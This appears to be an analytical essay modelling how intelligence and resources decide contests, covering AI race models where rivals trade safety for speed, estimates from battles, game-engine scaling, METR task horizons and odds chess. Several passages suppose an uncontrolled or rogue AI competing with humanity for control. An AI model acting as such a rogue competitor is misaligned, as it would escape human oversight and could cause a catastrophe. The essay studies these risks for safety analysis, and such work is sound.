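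The deployment 2, 31, 31, 31, 23, 2 won in both groups. It puts 31 troops where many people put 30, and 2 on the outer fields, where many put none or one. Against someone who plays 30, 30, 30, 30, 0, 0, it wins five of the six fields. It averaged 3.83 fields won against the students and 3.77 against the readers, while the even split averaged 2.33 and 2.09.

Arad and Rubinstein also checked the deployments that nobody had chosen and found that none would have done better against the students than the winner's. A superintelligence that entered the tournament with one fixed deployment could therefore have matched the human winner's score of 3.83 fields but not beaten it. A player of ordinary intelligence who could see each opponent's deployment would have won five of the six fields every time, by conceding the most heavily defended field and sending one more troop than the opponent to each of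 the others.

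## What changes when both sides choose how much to spend

The calculations so far mostly assumed that each side used all of a fixed stock of resources. In many contests the rivals choose how much to commit, so intelligence affects the result through both the odds and each side's willingness to commit resources. The resource ratio ρ is then a result of the model instead of an assumption.

Suppose the prize is worth V to either side, a unit of spending costs both sides the same, and neither side gets its spending back. If A spends x and B spends y, A's odds of winning are (mx/y)^r. If p is A's chance of winning, A's expected profit is pV − x and B's is (1 − p)V − y. An equilibrium is a pair of spending levels at which neither side would gain by changing only its own.

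### Finding the equilibrium

1. If A raises its spending by 1 percent, its odds rise by about r percent and its chance of winning rises by about r × p(1 − p) percentage points. One more unit of spending therefore adds r × p(1 − p)/x to p.
2. A keeps spending until the last unit earns back exactly one unit, so V × r × p(1 − p)/x = 1. This gives x = rV × p(1 − p).
3. The same reasoning for B gives y = rV × p(1 − p). Both sides spend the same amount, whatever m is.
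4. Since x = y, A's odds are m^r. Putting the matching value of p into step 2, each side spends rV × m^r/(1 + m^r)².

| m | r | Each side spends | A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125V | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25V | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50V | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.22V | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.083V | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0098V | 99% |

The more intelligent side doesn't outspend its rival. A 1 percent rise in spending shifts the odds by the same proportion whichever side makes it, so both sides have the same reason to stop at the same level of spending.

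### Cheap and lopsided, or costly and even

A multiplier on A's effort makes the contest more one-sided and lowers both sides' spending. With r = 1, raising m from 1 to 10 raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 91 percent and cuts each side's spending by two thirds. B spends little because more effort would hardly improve its chance, so A can spend less too. At m = 10, A's expected profit is 0.83V and B's is 0.008V.

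Greater decisiveness raises spending in an even contest without changing either side's chances. With m = 1, each side spends rV/4 and wins half the time, so doubling r from 1 to 2 doubles the spending. With fixed budgets, the same change cut A's chance in the running case from 9.1 to 1 percent because A had fewer resources than B. That disadvantage disappears if A can spend as much as B.

The effort multiplier m and decisiveness r interact in their effect on spending. With m = 10, spending rises with r only until r is about 0.67, where each side spends 0.097V. Beyond that, spending falls because A's growing lead discourages B more than the greater decisiveness encourages it.

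Reducing one side's errors has the same effect as increasing decisiveness. In the model with normally distributed luck, if both sides start with a σ of 1 and A stops making errors, each side's spending rises from 0.28V to 0.40V. A still wins half the time, so its expected profit falls by more than half. Better allocation acts as an effort multiplier. Against the rival that splits its budget 90/10 between equipment and labour, A has m = 1.67, so it wins 62.5 percent of the time and each side spends 0.23V.

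Low spending in lopsided contests depends on the leading side's effort lowering the return on the trailing side's effort, an assumption that *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* questions. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models cyberattack and defence with the opposite feedback, in which the defender's investment in AI raises the attacker's return on further investment. The weaker side in such a contest has less reason to give up, so a large multiplier need not lead to low spending.

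The equal spending also depends on equal stakes. Each side spends r × p(1 − p) times its own valuation of the prize, so the ratio of spending equals the ratio of valuations. If m = 10 but the prize is worth ten times as much to B, perhaps because B is fighting for survival, B spends ten times as much as A and the contest is even. This matches the running case with m = 10, except that B's tenfold advantage now comes from valuing the prize more.

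### When the weaker side sometimes stays out

The formulas hold only if B would rather compete than spend nothing. B's expected profit in equilibrium is (1 − p)(1 − rp)V, which is negative if r is greater than 1/p, that is, if

r > 1 + m^(−r)

Above that threshold, there is no equilibrium in which each side settles on one level of spending. The threshold is r = 2 for equal sides, about 1.38 for m = 2, 1.08 for m = 10 and 1.01 for m = 100. Someone who models a large advantage in intelligence can therefore use the simple formulas only if r is no more than slightly above 1.

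When m = 10 and r = 2, the formulas give spending of 0.020V for each side and a 1 percent chance that B wins, so B would spend twice what it expected to win. B would do better to stay out. But if B always stayed out, A would cut its spending to almost nothing, and B could then win by spending very little.

In equilibrium, B has to randomize, spending nothing 90 percent of the time and 0.5V the other 10 percent, while A always spends 0.05V. When B competes, the two effective efforts are equal, so each side wins half the time. A therefore wins 95 percent of contests overall. Each side spends 0.05V on average, as in the all-pay limit, and B's average profit is zero.

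In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) reach a related result for a winner-takes-all race in which teams must invest in research. They find that only the most competitive teams take part, and so expect the number of competitors to stay small.

### When fixed budgets are the better assumption

A side can't spend more than it has, and it may want to spend less. Suppose A owns 10 units and B owns 100, as in the running case, and each keeps whatever it doesn't spend. With r = 1, A's chance of winning depends on how much the prize is worth in the same units.

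| Value of the prize | A's chance, m = 1 | A's chance, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 91% |
| 100 | 32% | 91% |
| 200 | 22% | 71% |
| 400 | 16% | 50% |
| 1,210 or more | 9.1% | 50% |

If the prize is worth 100 and m = 1, A would like to spend 25 but has only 10. B's best reply is to spend about 22, because each further unit would add less than one unit to its expected winnings. If m = 10, each side wants to spend only 8.3, which is within A's budget, and B leaves nearly 92 units unused.

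As the prize grows, B spends more and A can't match the increase. B spends its whole budget once the prize reaches 400 if m = 10, or 1,210 if m = 1, and beyond that point A's chances are the same as in the fixed-budget model. Assuming fixed budgets when the prize is modest underestimates the more intelligent side's chance of winning, putting it at 50 percent instead of 91 in this example.

Fixed budgets suit a war of survival, where the prize is worth more than anything else either side could buy. They also suit conflicts too short for anyone to raise money or build hardware, and contests over resources that have no other use. Chosen spending is usually more realistic for lobbying, lawsuits or competition for customers. A developer that can borrow against future profits falls in between, because its budget grows with the prize.

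### AI races in which the price is safety

Models of AI races mostly leave money out. The rivals choose how much safety to give up, and everyone suffers if something goes wrong. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety is certain to win, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a parameter called enmity.

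Each team's capability is fixed in this model, and no team can buy more. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, the leader chooses no safety when the teams are tied, 0.5 with a lead of 0.45, and full safety with a lead of 0.9 or more. A larger lead therefore reduces danger, much as a lopsided contest reduces spending in the multiplier model.

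Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. Performance is again capability minus safety, but now

odds of A winning = e^(r × (A's performance − B's performance))

(They write decisiveness as m.) This is Hirshleifer's difference form. If performance is the logarithm of effective effort, the difference form is also the ratio form, and a lead in capability is the logarithm of an effort multiplier. The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is the limit as r goes to infinity.

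Two equally capable states that know they are equal show what r does. If one of them gives up a small amount of safety, its chance of winning rises by r/4 times that amount, and winning instead of losing is worth enmity times the safety level. The cost is half the amount of safety given up, because it wins half the time. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

safety = 2/(r × enmity), up to a maximum of 1

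With an enmity of 0.9, both states are fully safe at r = 2. Safety falls to 0.74 at r = 3 and 0.37 at r = 6, so doubling r from 3 to 6 raises the risk of disaster from 26 to 63 percent, while each state still wins half the time. Spending on an even contest followed the same pattern.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, under most parameter values, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones. They prove that when states know nobody's capability, or only their own, risk rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher as decisiveness (r) goes to infinity than as it goes to zero.

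Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical evidence that illustrates their argument more than it tests it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and pressing ahead despite safety worries. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret the growing certainty as growing decisiveness. But someone can be sure that a bomb is possible without being sure that a small lead will decide who builds it first. The United States had also entered the war by then, which could explain its spending and risk-taking.

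### Revealing capabilities

Learning each other's capabilities makes states compete less if the gap is wide, but makes them cut safety to get ahead if they are close. The second effect is stronger in very decisive races, where a tiny lead settles the outcome. When each state knows only its own capability, it is mainly the less capable ones that take large risks, and a weak state seldom wins a decisive race unless its rival is weak too.

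In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are safer than private ones when r is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. But making capabilities public does not always add much risk. For the same values in the limit of infinite r, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' report give a disaster risk of about 49.5 percent whether capabilities are public or private. If μ is 2, the risk is 30 percent with private capabilities and 38 percent with public ones. The risk is lower still when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, at 20 percent for μ = 1.44 and zero for μ = 2.

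These are one-off races, but secrecy looks worse if rivals are trying to keep an agreement to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal capabilities become visible only after a deployment lag. A longer lag makes breaking the agreement more attractive, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

### Where other race models put capability

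The link between decisiveness and danger also appears in models where players make quite different choices. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, players choose how much to restrain a technology, and the ratio form converts their lack of restraint into chances of winning. If the exponent is high enough, everyone abandons restraint, even if they value winning very little compared with avoiding a catastrophe.

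Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to pause or to race, with racing carrying a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states start out equal and one pauses, racing multiplies the other's odds of winning by 4.5 when the noise term is 0.1 and by 2.1 when it is 0.2. If the winner takes everything, a state whose rival has paused does better to pause too only if catastrophe is bad enough relative to victory. It must be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good when the noise term is 0.1, but only 0.76 times when it is 0.2.

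A newer model separates capability from decisiveness more clearly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three laboratories that choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. More capable AI speeds up research equally for every laboratory, by a factor of ten over the period the model covers. Decisiveness is a separate parameter that sets how much each month of head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. In the baseline, a one-year lead multiplies the odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

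| Decisiveness | Share spent on capability research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Half the baseline | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice the baseline | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Each laboratory wins the prize a third of the time in every row. The figures come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan chose the baseline decisiveness so that the laboratories would spend 50 percent. The figures therefore show only how strongly the pace would respond if competition for the prize were what makes real laboratories hurry, not whether it is.

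| Model | What each side chooses | Where capability enters |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety | A fixed amount added to the score |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Safety | A fixed amount added to performance |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | A gap that combines research progress, computing power and GDP |
| Polborn | Restraint | No separate place |
| Gan | Share of computing power for research | Research productivity, the same for every laboratory |

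Only the first three models let one side be more capable than the other. In the first two, a wide, publicly known gap makes the race safer because the leader can take precautions without much risk of losing. This applies to a leading developer that would itself suffer in a disaster, but not to an uncontrolled AI competing with humanity, because the AI's victory may be the disaster and a large lead gives it no reason to slow down.

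## Telling the possibilities apart with data

A record of wins and losses can show where intelligence enters a contest, provided that the rivals' resources vary. The method relies on the straight line of the multiplier model:

ln(odds) = r × ln ρ + r × ln m

The slope of the line is the decisiveness, r, and its height at equal resources, where ln ρ = 0, is r × ln m. An analyst who controls the contest can draw the line in four steps:

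1. Choose one opponent, B, and keep it the same throughout.
2. Let a fairly weak player A face B many times at each of several resource ratios, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3.
3. Convert A's share of wins at each ratio, p, into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and plot them against ln ρ.
4. Do the same with stronger players and compare the lines.

The comparison is circular unless stronger players are identified by something other than their contest results, such as a separate test or the amount of training.

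| What the stronger player brings | Chance at ρ = 0.1 | At ρ = 1 | At ρ = 10 | Change in the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (r = 1, m = 1) | 9.1% | 50% | 91% | None |
| A multiplier of 10 | 50% | 91% | 99% | Moves up, same slope |
| Decisiveness of 2 | 1.0% | 50% | 99% | Steeper, same height at ρ = 1 |
| A gain capped at m = 2 | 17% | 67% | 95% | Moves up, but only so far |

An analyst can't detect a cap from data on one strong player, because a capped gain that has reached m = 2 looks like any other multiplier of 2. The analyst needs data on players at several levels of intelligence to see whether the line keeps moving up or the steps between levels shrink. Changing the opponent can show where the cap comes from. A more careful B lowers the cap if A gains only by avoiding mistakes that B makes, but leaves it unchanged if A is short of some physical input.

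Neutral errors on one side change the line's slope just as decisiveness does, so the analyst also needs matches between two strong players. Suppose each player's luck is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for weak players and zero for strong ones. A side with half its opponent's resources then wins 31 percent of the time if both players are weak, 24 percent if only one is strong, and never if both are. If the extra decisiveness comes from a better judge, replacing weak players with strong ones does not change the win rate.

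Another test is to multiply both sides' resources by the same number. In the ratio form, this leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged. If the chances do change, A may have a head start or ideas that B can't reach, and no single multiplier m will describe its advantage.

### What equal matches leave open

Most comparisons of AI systems with people try to give both the same time or the same tools. Such comparisons identify only the product r × ln m. If A wins 80 percent of the matches, its odds are 4 to 1, and every row of the table fits that result equally well.

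| r | m | A's chance with a quarter of B's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 20% |

A second set of matches, with A on a quarter of B's resources, would tell the rows apart.

Equal matches can still rule out the model in which intelligence only raises r, because under that model A wins half of them. A true win rate above half means that A has some other advantage. This need not be an unlimited multiplier, since A could also win more than half by avoiding serious mistakes or by having a resource the analyst overlooked. The record must also be long enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. A fair coin gives 55 or more heads in 100 tosses 18 percent of the time, but 550 or more in 1,000 less than one time in a thousand.

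Measuring the slope precisely takes a large handicap. Suppose r = 1 and m = 1, and the analyst runs 100 contests at equal resources and 100 with A handicapped. If the handicap leaves A with half of B's resources, the standard error of the estimated r is 0.42, which is too large to tell 0.5 from 1. With a tenth of B's resources, the standard error falls to 0.17. With a hundredth, it rises to 0.22 because A wins only about one of the 100 handicapped contests.

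In the extreme case, the record contains no losses. Jia and colleagues explain that estimation fails if one group of contestants always beats another, because doubling the winners' strength always makes the record more probable. The data then give only a lower bound on that strength, not a best fit. If an AI has won all 100 of its matches against human experts, its true win rate is probably above 97 percent. At r = 1, that means a multiplier of at least 33, but it could also be 33 million. To estimate the multiplier, someone would have to handicap the AI until it started to lose.

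### Rivals who choose their own effort

In historical data the rivals choose how much to spend, and their choices may depend on their skill. With equal stakes and costs, for example, both sides may spend the same amount whatever the value of m. Every contest then has ln ρ = 0, and even perfect records of thousands of contests couldn't separate r from m. The analyst would need contests in which the stakes, and therefore the spending, differ between the rivals for reasons unrelated to skill.

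Budgets and circumstances vary in practice, but the variation can be misleading. If generals commit just enough troops for an even chance of winning, one with m = 10 brings a tenth of the enemy's numbers and one with m = 2 brings half, and both win half their battles. An analyst who compared results with troop numbers and ignored skill would find an exponent of zero, even if the true r were 2.

Economists call this problem endogeneity, which means that an explanatory variable is correlated with the part of the outcome that the model leaves unexplained. Jia and colleagues describe another version, in which the result feeds back into effort. A basketball team with a large lead rests its best players in the fourth quarter, and a team that can no longer reach the playoffs may stop trying. In an earlier study of professional basketball, Jia therefore dropped every game in which one team led by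 at least 20 points after three quarters, and all regular-season games after March 31. Dropping the games with large leads probably makes strength look less decisive than it is, because stronger teams build most of those leads.

Jia and colleagues recommend instrumental variables, which are correlated with effort but have no other connection to the outcome. Researchers studying civil conflict have used rainfall. Good instruments are rare in war, however, and rain may also affect the outcome directly by slowing one army more than the other. Researchers experimenting with AI systems can avoid this problem by assigning computing power at random.

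Measurement error can bias the estimates even when nobody adjusts their effort. Analysts rarely observe effort directly, so they use casualties, headcounts or spending as stand-ins, and the errors in these measures make the fitted line too flat. If error accounts for half the variance in the measured log ratio, the fitted slope is roughly half the true one. Analysts calculate ln m by dividing the line's height at equal resources by its slope, so a slope that is too flat can greatly exaggerate the multiplier. For example, if r = 1 and m = 10, the true height is 2.3. If measurement error halves the slope and hardly changes the height, the analyst calculates ln m as 2.3/0.5 and concludes that m is about 100.

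### Estimates from battlefields

In *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, Hwang (2009) estimated the exponent r from 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, measuring resources by number of troops. The estimate was 0.70, with a standard error of 0.12. With that exponent, an army with twice as many troops as its enemy wins 62 percent of the time, and an army with a tenth as many wins 17 percent.

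Hwang fitted the straight line from the start of this section, adding terms that let its height differ between armies and between wars. An army's term represents r × ln m, so dividing it by r and exponentiating gives the army's effort multiplier relative to the others. That multiplier covers everything about an army except its size, including weapons and morale as well as generalship.

For the Second World War, Hwang found an exponent of 3.42, with a standard error of 0.68, from 188 observations. At that exponent, a side with twice the enemy's strength wins 91 percent of the time, and a side with a tenth of the enemy's strength wins about once in 2,600 battles. The increase in the exponent over three centuries may come from a change in measurement rather than from war becoming far more decisive. The later data use ratios of "combat power", a historian's estimate of each army's strength, while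 the earlier data use headcounts. A better measure of strength would give a steeper line even if the nature of war had not changed. The difference between the exponents matters a great deal for the running case, but these data can't show how much of it reflects a change in war.

Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, treated success in battles from 1600 to 1973 as the output of a military production function with both material and non-material inputs. They contrasted their results with other writers' recent emphasis on technology. Studies of this kind come closest to measuring the contribution of intelligence to war, but they depend on ratings of qualities such as leadership and morale. Historians who knew the result of each battle supplied those ratings, so they may have rated the winning side's leadership too highly.

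Hwang also used the seventeenth-century battles to compare the formulas. He built a more general function with one additional parameter, which equals 0 for Hirshleifer's difference form and approaches 1 for the ratio form. He estimated the parameter at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, so the battles fit the ratio form well and are hard to reconcile with the difference form.

Telling the ratio form from a model with normally distributed luck is much harder. Jia and colleagues cite one comparison that favoured the normal curve on several data sets, another that favoured the logistic curve, and a survey that concluded that a convincing test would take an unrealistic amount of data. They suggest comparing models by their Bayes factor, the probability of the observed results under one model divided by their probability under the other. By a common convention, a factor of 100 counts as decisive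 evidence.

Lopsided contests make this test easier. Say both curves give a side with half its opponent's resources a one-in-three chance of winning. If the weaker side has a tenth of its opponent's resources, an analyst would need nearly 3,000 contests to tell the curves apart reliably. If it has a hundredth, the predictions differ about fivefold, and fewer than 1,000 contests would be enough. Contests that lopsided are rare in history, but an experimenter can easily stage them between programs.

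### The AlphaZero results as an exercise

Board games offer better data, because the experimenter knows how much computing power each player had. The odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' computing power raised to an exponent. Jones's Hex ratings imply an exponent of 1.25, so a player with twice the computing power has odds of 2^1.25 = 2.38, or a 70 percent chance of winning.

| Game | What the players have more of | Exponent | Chance with twice as much | Chance with ten times as much |
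|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, fitted slope | Training compute | 1.25 | 70% | 95% |
| Hex, "two thirds" rule | Training compute | 1 | 67% | 91% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training compute | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |
| Connect Four | Network size | 0.88 | 65% | 88% |
| Pentago | Network size | 0.87 | 65% | 88% |

The last three rows come from Neumann and Gros, whose percentages count a draw as half a win.

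The first two rows describe the same experiment and disagree slightly. Jones's two-thirds rule, which matches the toy model of random draws, implies an exponent of 1. Neumann and Gros point this out and estimate the exponent in his data at about 1.3. The difference is small at twice the compute, but at a hundred times the compute, an exponent of 1 gives odds of 100 to 1 and an exponent of 1.25 gives 316 to 1. To match the fitted slope, the toy model would have to give a player 2.4 times as many draws for twice the compute, which makes it a less appealing explanation.

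None of these exponents measures decisiveness alone, because each combines how compute produces skill with how skill wins games. In Connect Four, for example, Neumann and Gros found that the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.62, so ten times the compute goes with a network about 4.2 times as large. Strength grows as size to the power 0.88, so the larger network is about 3.5 times as strong. At odds of 3.5 to 1, it beats the smaller network 78 percent of the time. A better training method could change how the best size grows with compute, even if the rules of Connect Four stayed the same.

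The last step, from strength to odds, adds no information, because "strength" here means whatever number gives the correct odds. Measuring the decisiveness of the game itself would require a measure of skill that doesn't come from win rates, such as the share of positions in which a player finds the best move. Without one, an exponent of 0.55 could mean that skill grows slowly with compute, that luck has a large effect on who wins, or some of both.

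Later work shows that the exponents can easily change even when the networks do not. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) took trained Connect Four networks and varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how often a player chooses a move other than the one its search ranks highest. This changed the exponent for network size. Part of the change happened at low temperatures, where the players were no less likely to choose the best moves. Neumann and Gros attribute this to temperature's effect on which positions come up.

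In Oware and Checkers, strength rose with network size and then abruptly fell. Perfect play can't explain the fall in Oware, because networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings. Neumann and Gros found that the larger networks had become better at common late-game positions but worse at early ones, which matter more. The exponent is negative past the turning point, so a player with more resources is more likely to lose.

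Perfect play sets the limit in Connect Four. The largest networks came within 10 Elo points of a program that plays perfectly, and a bigger network gains nothing beyond that point. In Hex, Jones found that the compute needed for perfect play rises sevenfold with each step up in board size. An exponent from a small game therefore stops applying at a lower level of compute than one from a large game.

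Jones's result on trading training compute for compute during play comes very close to the procedure described above. Here, compute during play is the resource and training is the source of intelligence. Ten times as much training cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15 across a range of ratings. An effort multiplier would produce this constant sideways shift, so a tenfold increase in training corresponds to m of about 15.

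Jones also found that when two agents use the same compute during play, ten times the training is worth about 500 Elo points, or odds of 17.8 to 1. Since m^r = 17.8 and m = 15, r is about 1.06. The better-trained agent would win about 95 percent of the time with equal compute, and about 61 percent of the time with a tenth of its opponent's compute. These figures assume that both of Jones's slopes hold over the same range. The slopes can't hold everywhere, because ratings level off near perfect play and more training can't save any more compute during play once an agent considers only one position per move.

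The same approach could explain why the Hex exponent is more than twice the one for Connect Four and Pentago. Jones made his Hex networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros kept depth fixed for the other two games, so the studies differed in both the games and the networks. Training both kinds of network on all three games would show whether the games or the networks account for the difference.

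### Strength can grow after win rates stop

Anyone who tracks AI progress has to choose the scale carefully, because the odds of winning have no upper limit while the probability of winning can't exceed 100 percent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms make effective compute grow exponentially for both, but the first developer's grows faster. The paper calls a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

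Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up near the limit. A measure that grows fairly smoothly without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Strength in a game, measured by odds, can be mighty while the win rate against a fixed opponent is meek.

Suppose two chess programs start out as strong as a particular human player. One program's strength grows tenfold each year and the other's threefold, while the human doesn't improve.

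| Year | Leader beats the human | Follower beats the human | Leader beats follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 75% | 77% |
| 2 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 98.8% | 99.2% |

The gap between the programs falls from 16 percentage points to about one when they play the human, but it keeps widening when they play each other. As a real example, Fogelson and colleagues note that cheap smartphones can now beat the world chess champion, so better programs no longer matter for that purpose.

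A forecast about superintelligence therefore has to specify the opponent. If humanity's effective effort stays fixed and an AI already has a 99 percent chance of winning, more intelligence can add at most one percentage point. If the opponent is a rival AI that is also improving, staying ahead can decide the outcome. The same distinction matters for misuse. Fogelson and colleagues note that some dangerous abilities do most of their harm once they cross a fixed threshold, which cheaper systems eventually reach too, while attacks on defenders who adapt depend on relative strength.

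Playing strength has a limit in some games, such as Connect Four, where perfect play is known. Fogelson and colleagues say that strength may be unbounded in games whose best strategy is unknown, depending on the game and on whether draws are possible. If a careful opponent can always force a draw, even perfect play gains only a limited advantage.

### Tasks as opponents

The same line can describe how an AI performs on tasks, with the task in place of the opponent. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success at each length. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. If T is the length of a task and h is the 50 percent horizon, the curve is

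ln(odds of success) = slope × (ln h − ln T)

The task's length plays the part of B's effort, and h is the break-even point. A more capable model can move the whole curve towards longer tasks, which is what a multiplier does, or it can change the slope. Two horizons are enough to calculate the slope. An 80 percent chance means odds of 4, so

slope = ln 4 / ln(50 percent horizon / 80 percent horizon)

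On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, which implies a slope of about 0.58 for the log odds of success against log task length. Making a task ten times as long therefore divides the odds of success by only 3.8, so the model fails a fair number of short tasks and completes a fair number of long ones.

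A flat slope is informative because the simplest theory of long tasks predicts a steeper one. Fogelson and colleagues describe a model in which a task consists of independent steps, each with the same small chance of a fatal error. The 50 percent horizon is then always 3.1 times the 80 percent horizon, which gives a slope of 1.22. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes both horizons ten times as long but does not change the slope, so reducing errors acts as a pure multiplier. This kind of gain has no limit on a fixed set of tasks, whereas a rival's mistakes would limit it in a contest.

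Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit that theory, probably because tasks that take people equally long differ in how hard they are for an AI. This makes human time an imperfect measure of the opponent's strength, and errors in that measure flatten the line, as they do for battles. Some of the flatness may therefore come from the tasks rather than the model. Extrapolations to high reliability differ widely. At a 99 percent success rate, METR's fitted curve gives a horizon of about 7 seconds, while a constant error rate with the same 50 percent horizon gives about 4 minutes.

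METR's estimate of the 50 percent horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If progress had only changed the slope, this horizon would have stayed the same. To find out whether the slope has changed as well, we need the 80 percent horizon. With the slope of Opus 4.5, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of about 67 minutes. If the measured 80 percent horizon is shorter than that, the curve has become flatter, and if it is longer, the curve has become steeper.

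The growth rates are weak evidence on whether the slope is changing, because the result depends on the starting date chosen for the trend. If the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons grow at the same rate, their ratio and the slope stay constant. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time of METR's 80 percent horizon at 4.2 months, or about 128 days. This is close to the 131-day figure, which suggests a stable slope. Compared with the 89-day figure, it suggests that the ratio of the horizons grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, which would lower the slope from 0.58 to about 0.43 in a year.

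METR's revisions and warnings also limit what anyone can infer from its estimates. The new set of tasks in January 2026 raised the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320 minutes, although the model had not changed. A correction in March then lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and said that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. As with the undefeated player, when a model succeeds at nearly every task, the results give only a lower bound on its horizon and very little information about its slope. A slope calculated from horizons on two different sets of tasks would also be unreliable.

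A time horizon also leaves out the AI's own resources. Plotting the horizon against the computing power used on each task would show how much the model gains from using more. Fogelson and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord that found sharply diminishing returns to additional computing power. If that holds generally, a model with a long horizon might gain little from using more computing power than a rival, and having a tenth as much might reduce its chance of winning by less than r = 1 implies. Testing this against people would require contests in which the opponent can respond, because a programming task can't.

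## Chess with pieces removed: how much material skill can replace

Chess players have long evened out mismatched games by removing pieces from the stronger player's side before the first move. They call this handicap "odds" (unrelated to the odds of winning), so an engine that gives queen odds starts without its queen. Odds chess varies skill and resources separately, which makes it the most direct test available of how much of one can replace the other. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full set is worth 39. Without its queen, the engine (side A) has 30 points against 39, a resource ratio of 0.77.

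### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tried to find how large a handicap he needed to beat Stockfish 14, an engine far stronger than any human. He put his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. Those ratings imply that, without a handicap, he would win one in 1.3 million games.

| Stockfish plays without | Resource ratio | Games | titotal's results |
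|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 0.92 | A few | Lost them all |
| A rook | 0.87 | About 50 | One win, about 2% |
| Two bishops | 0.85 | Four described | Two wins, about 50% |
| The queen | 0.77 | 10 | One loss, about 90% wins |

He tried to avoid blunders and traded pieces whenever he could. At queen odds, trading off all the knights and bishops leaves him with 27 points against 18, so Stockfish's material falls from 77 to 67 percent of his while the gap stays at 9 points. Such trades would make no difference in Hirshleifer's difference form, where only the gap counts, so the fact that they help is informal evidence for the ratio form.

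Point count is a crude measure of resources, though. Two-bishop odds are worth only one point more than rook odds, yet titotal's success rate was about 50 percent with two-bishop odds and 2 percent with rook odds. He explains that a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so in the opening he was in effect playing Stockfish with equal material.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles argued that the details of such a fight hardly matter, because the weaker player can't expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can win if he has an extra queen, and that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome. If people caught a rogue AI early, with the world's armies against it and its servers dependent on human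 electricity, the imbalance might be that large. He added that the experiment says very little about what would count as a queen in a real war.

### An engine that expects mistakes

The experiment gave only a lower bound on what skill can do at queen odds, because Stockfish isn't built to play from behind. It looks for the move that does best against the opponent's best reply. When it is a queen down, nearly every move loses to the best reply, and its search doesn't favor the one most likely to fool an amateur.

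*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain how a player can exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses. A player who picks randomly and equally among the three options can't be exploited, but gains no advantage over someone who always throws rock. Always throwing paper beats that opponent but loses to anyone who notices. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine about as strong as Stockfish in ordinary chess, now has versions that take this riskier approach. They retreat from trades even when doing so weakens their position, and steer for pawn structures few people have played.

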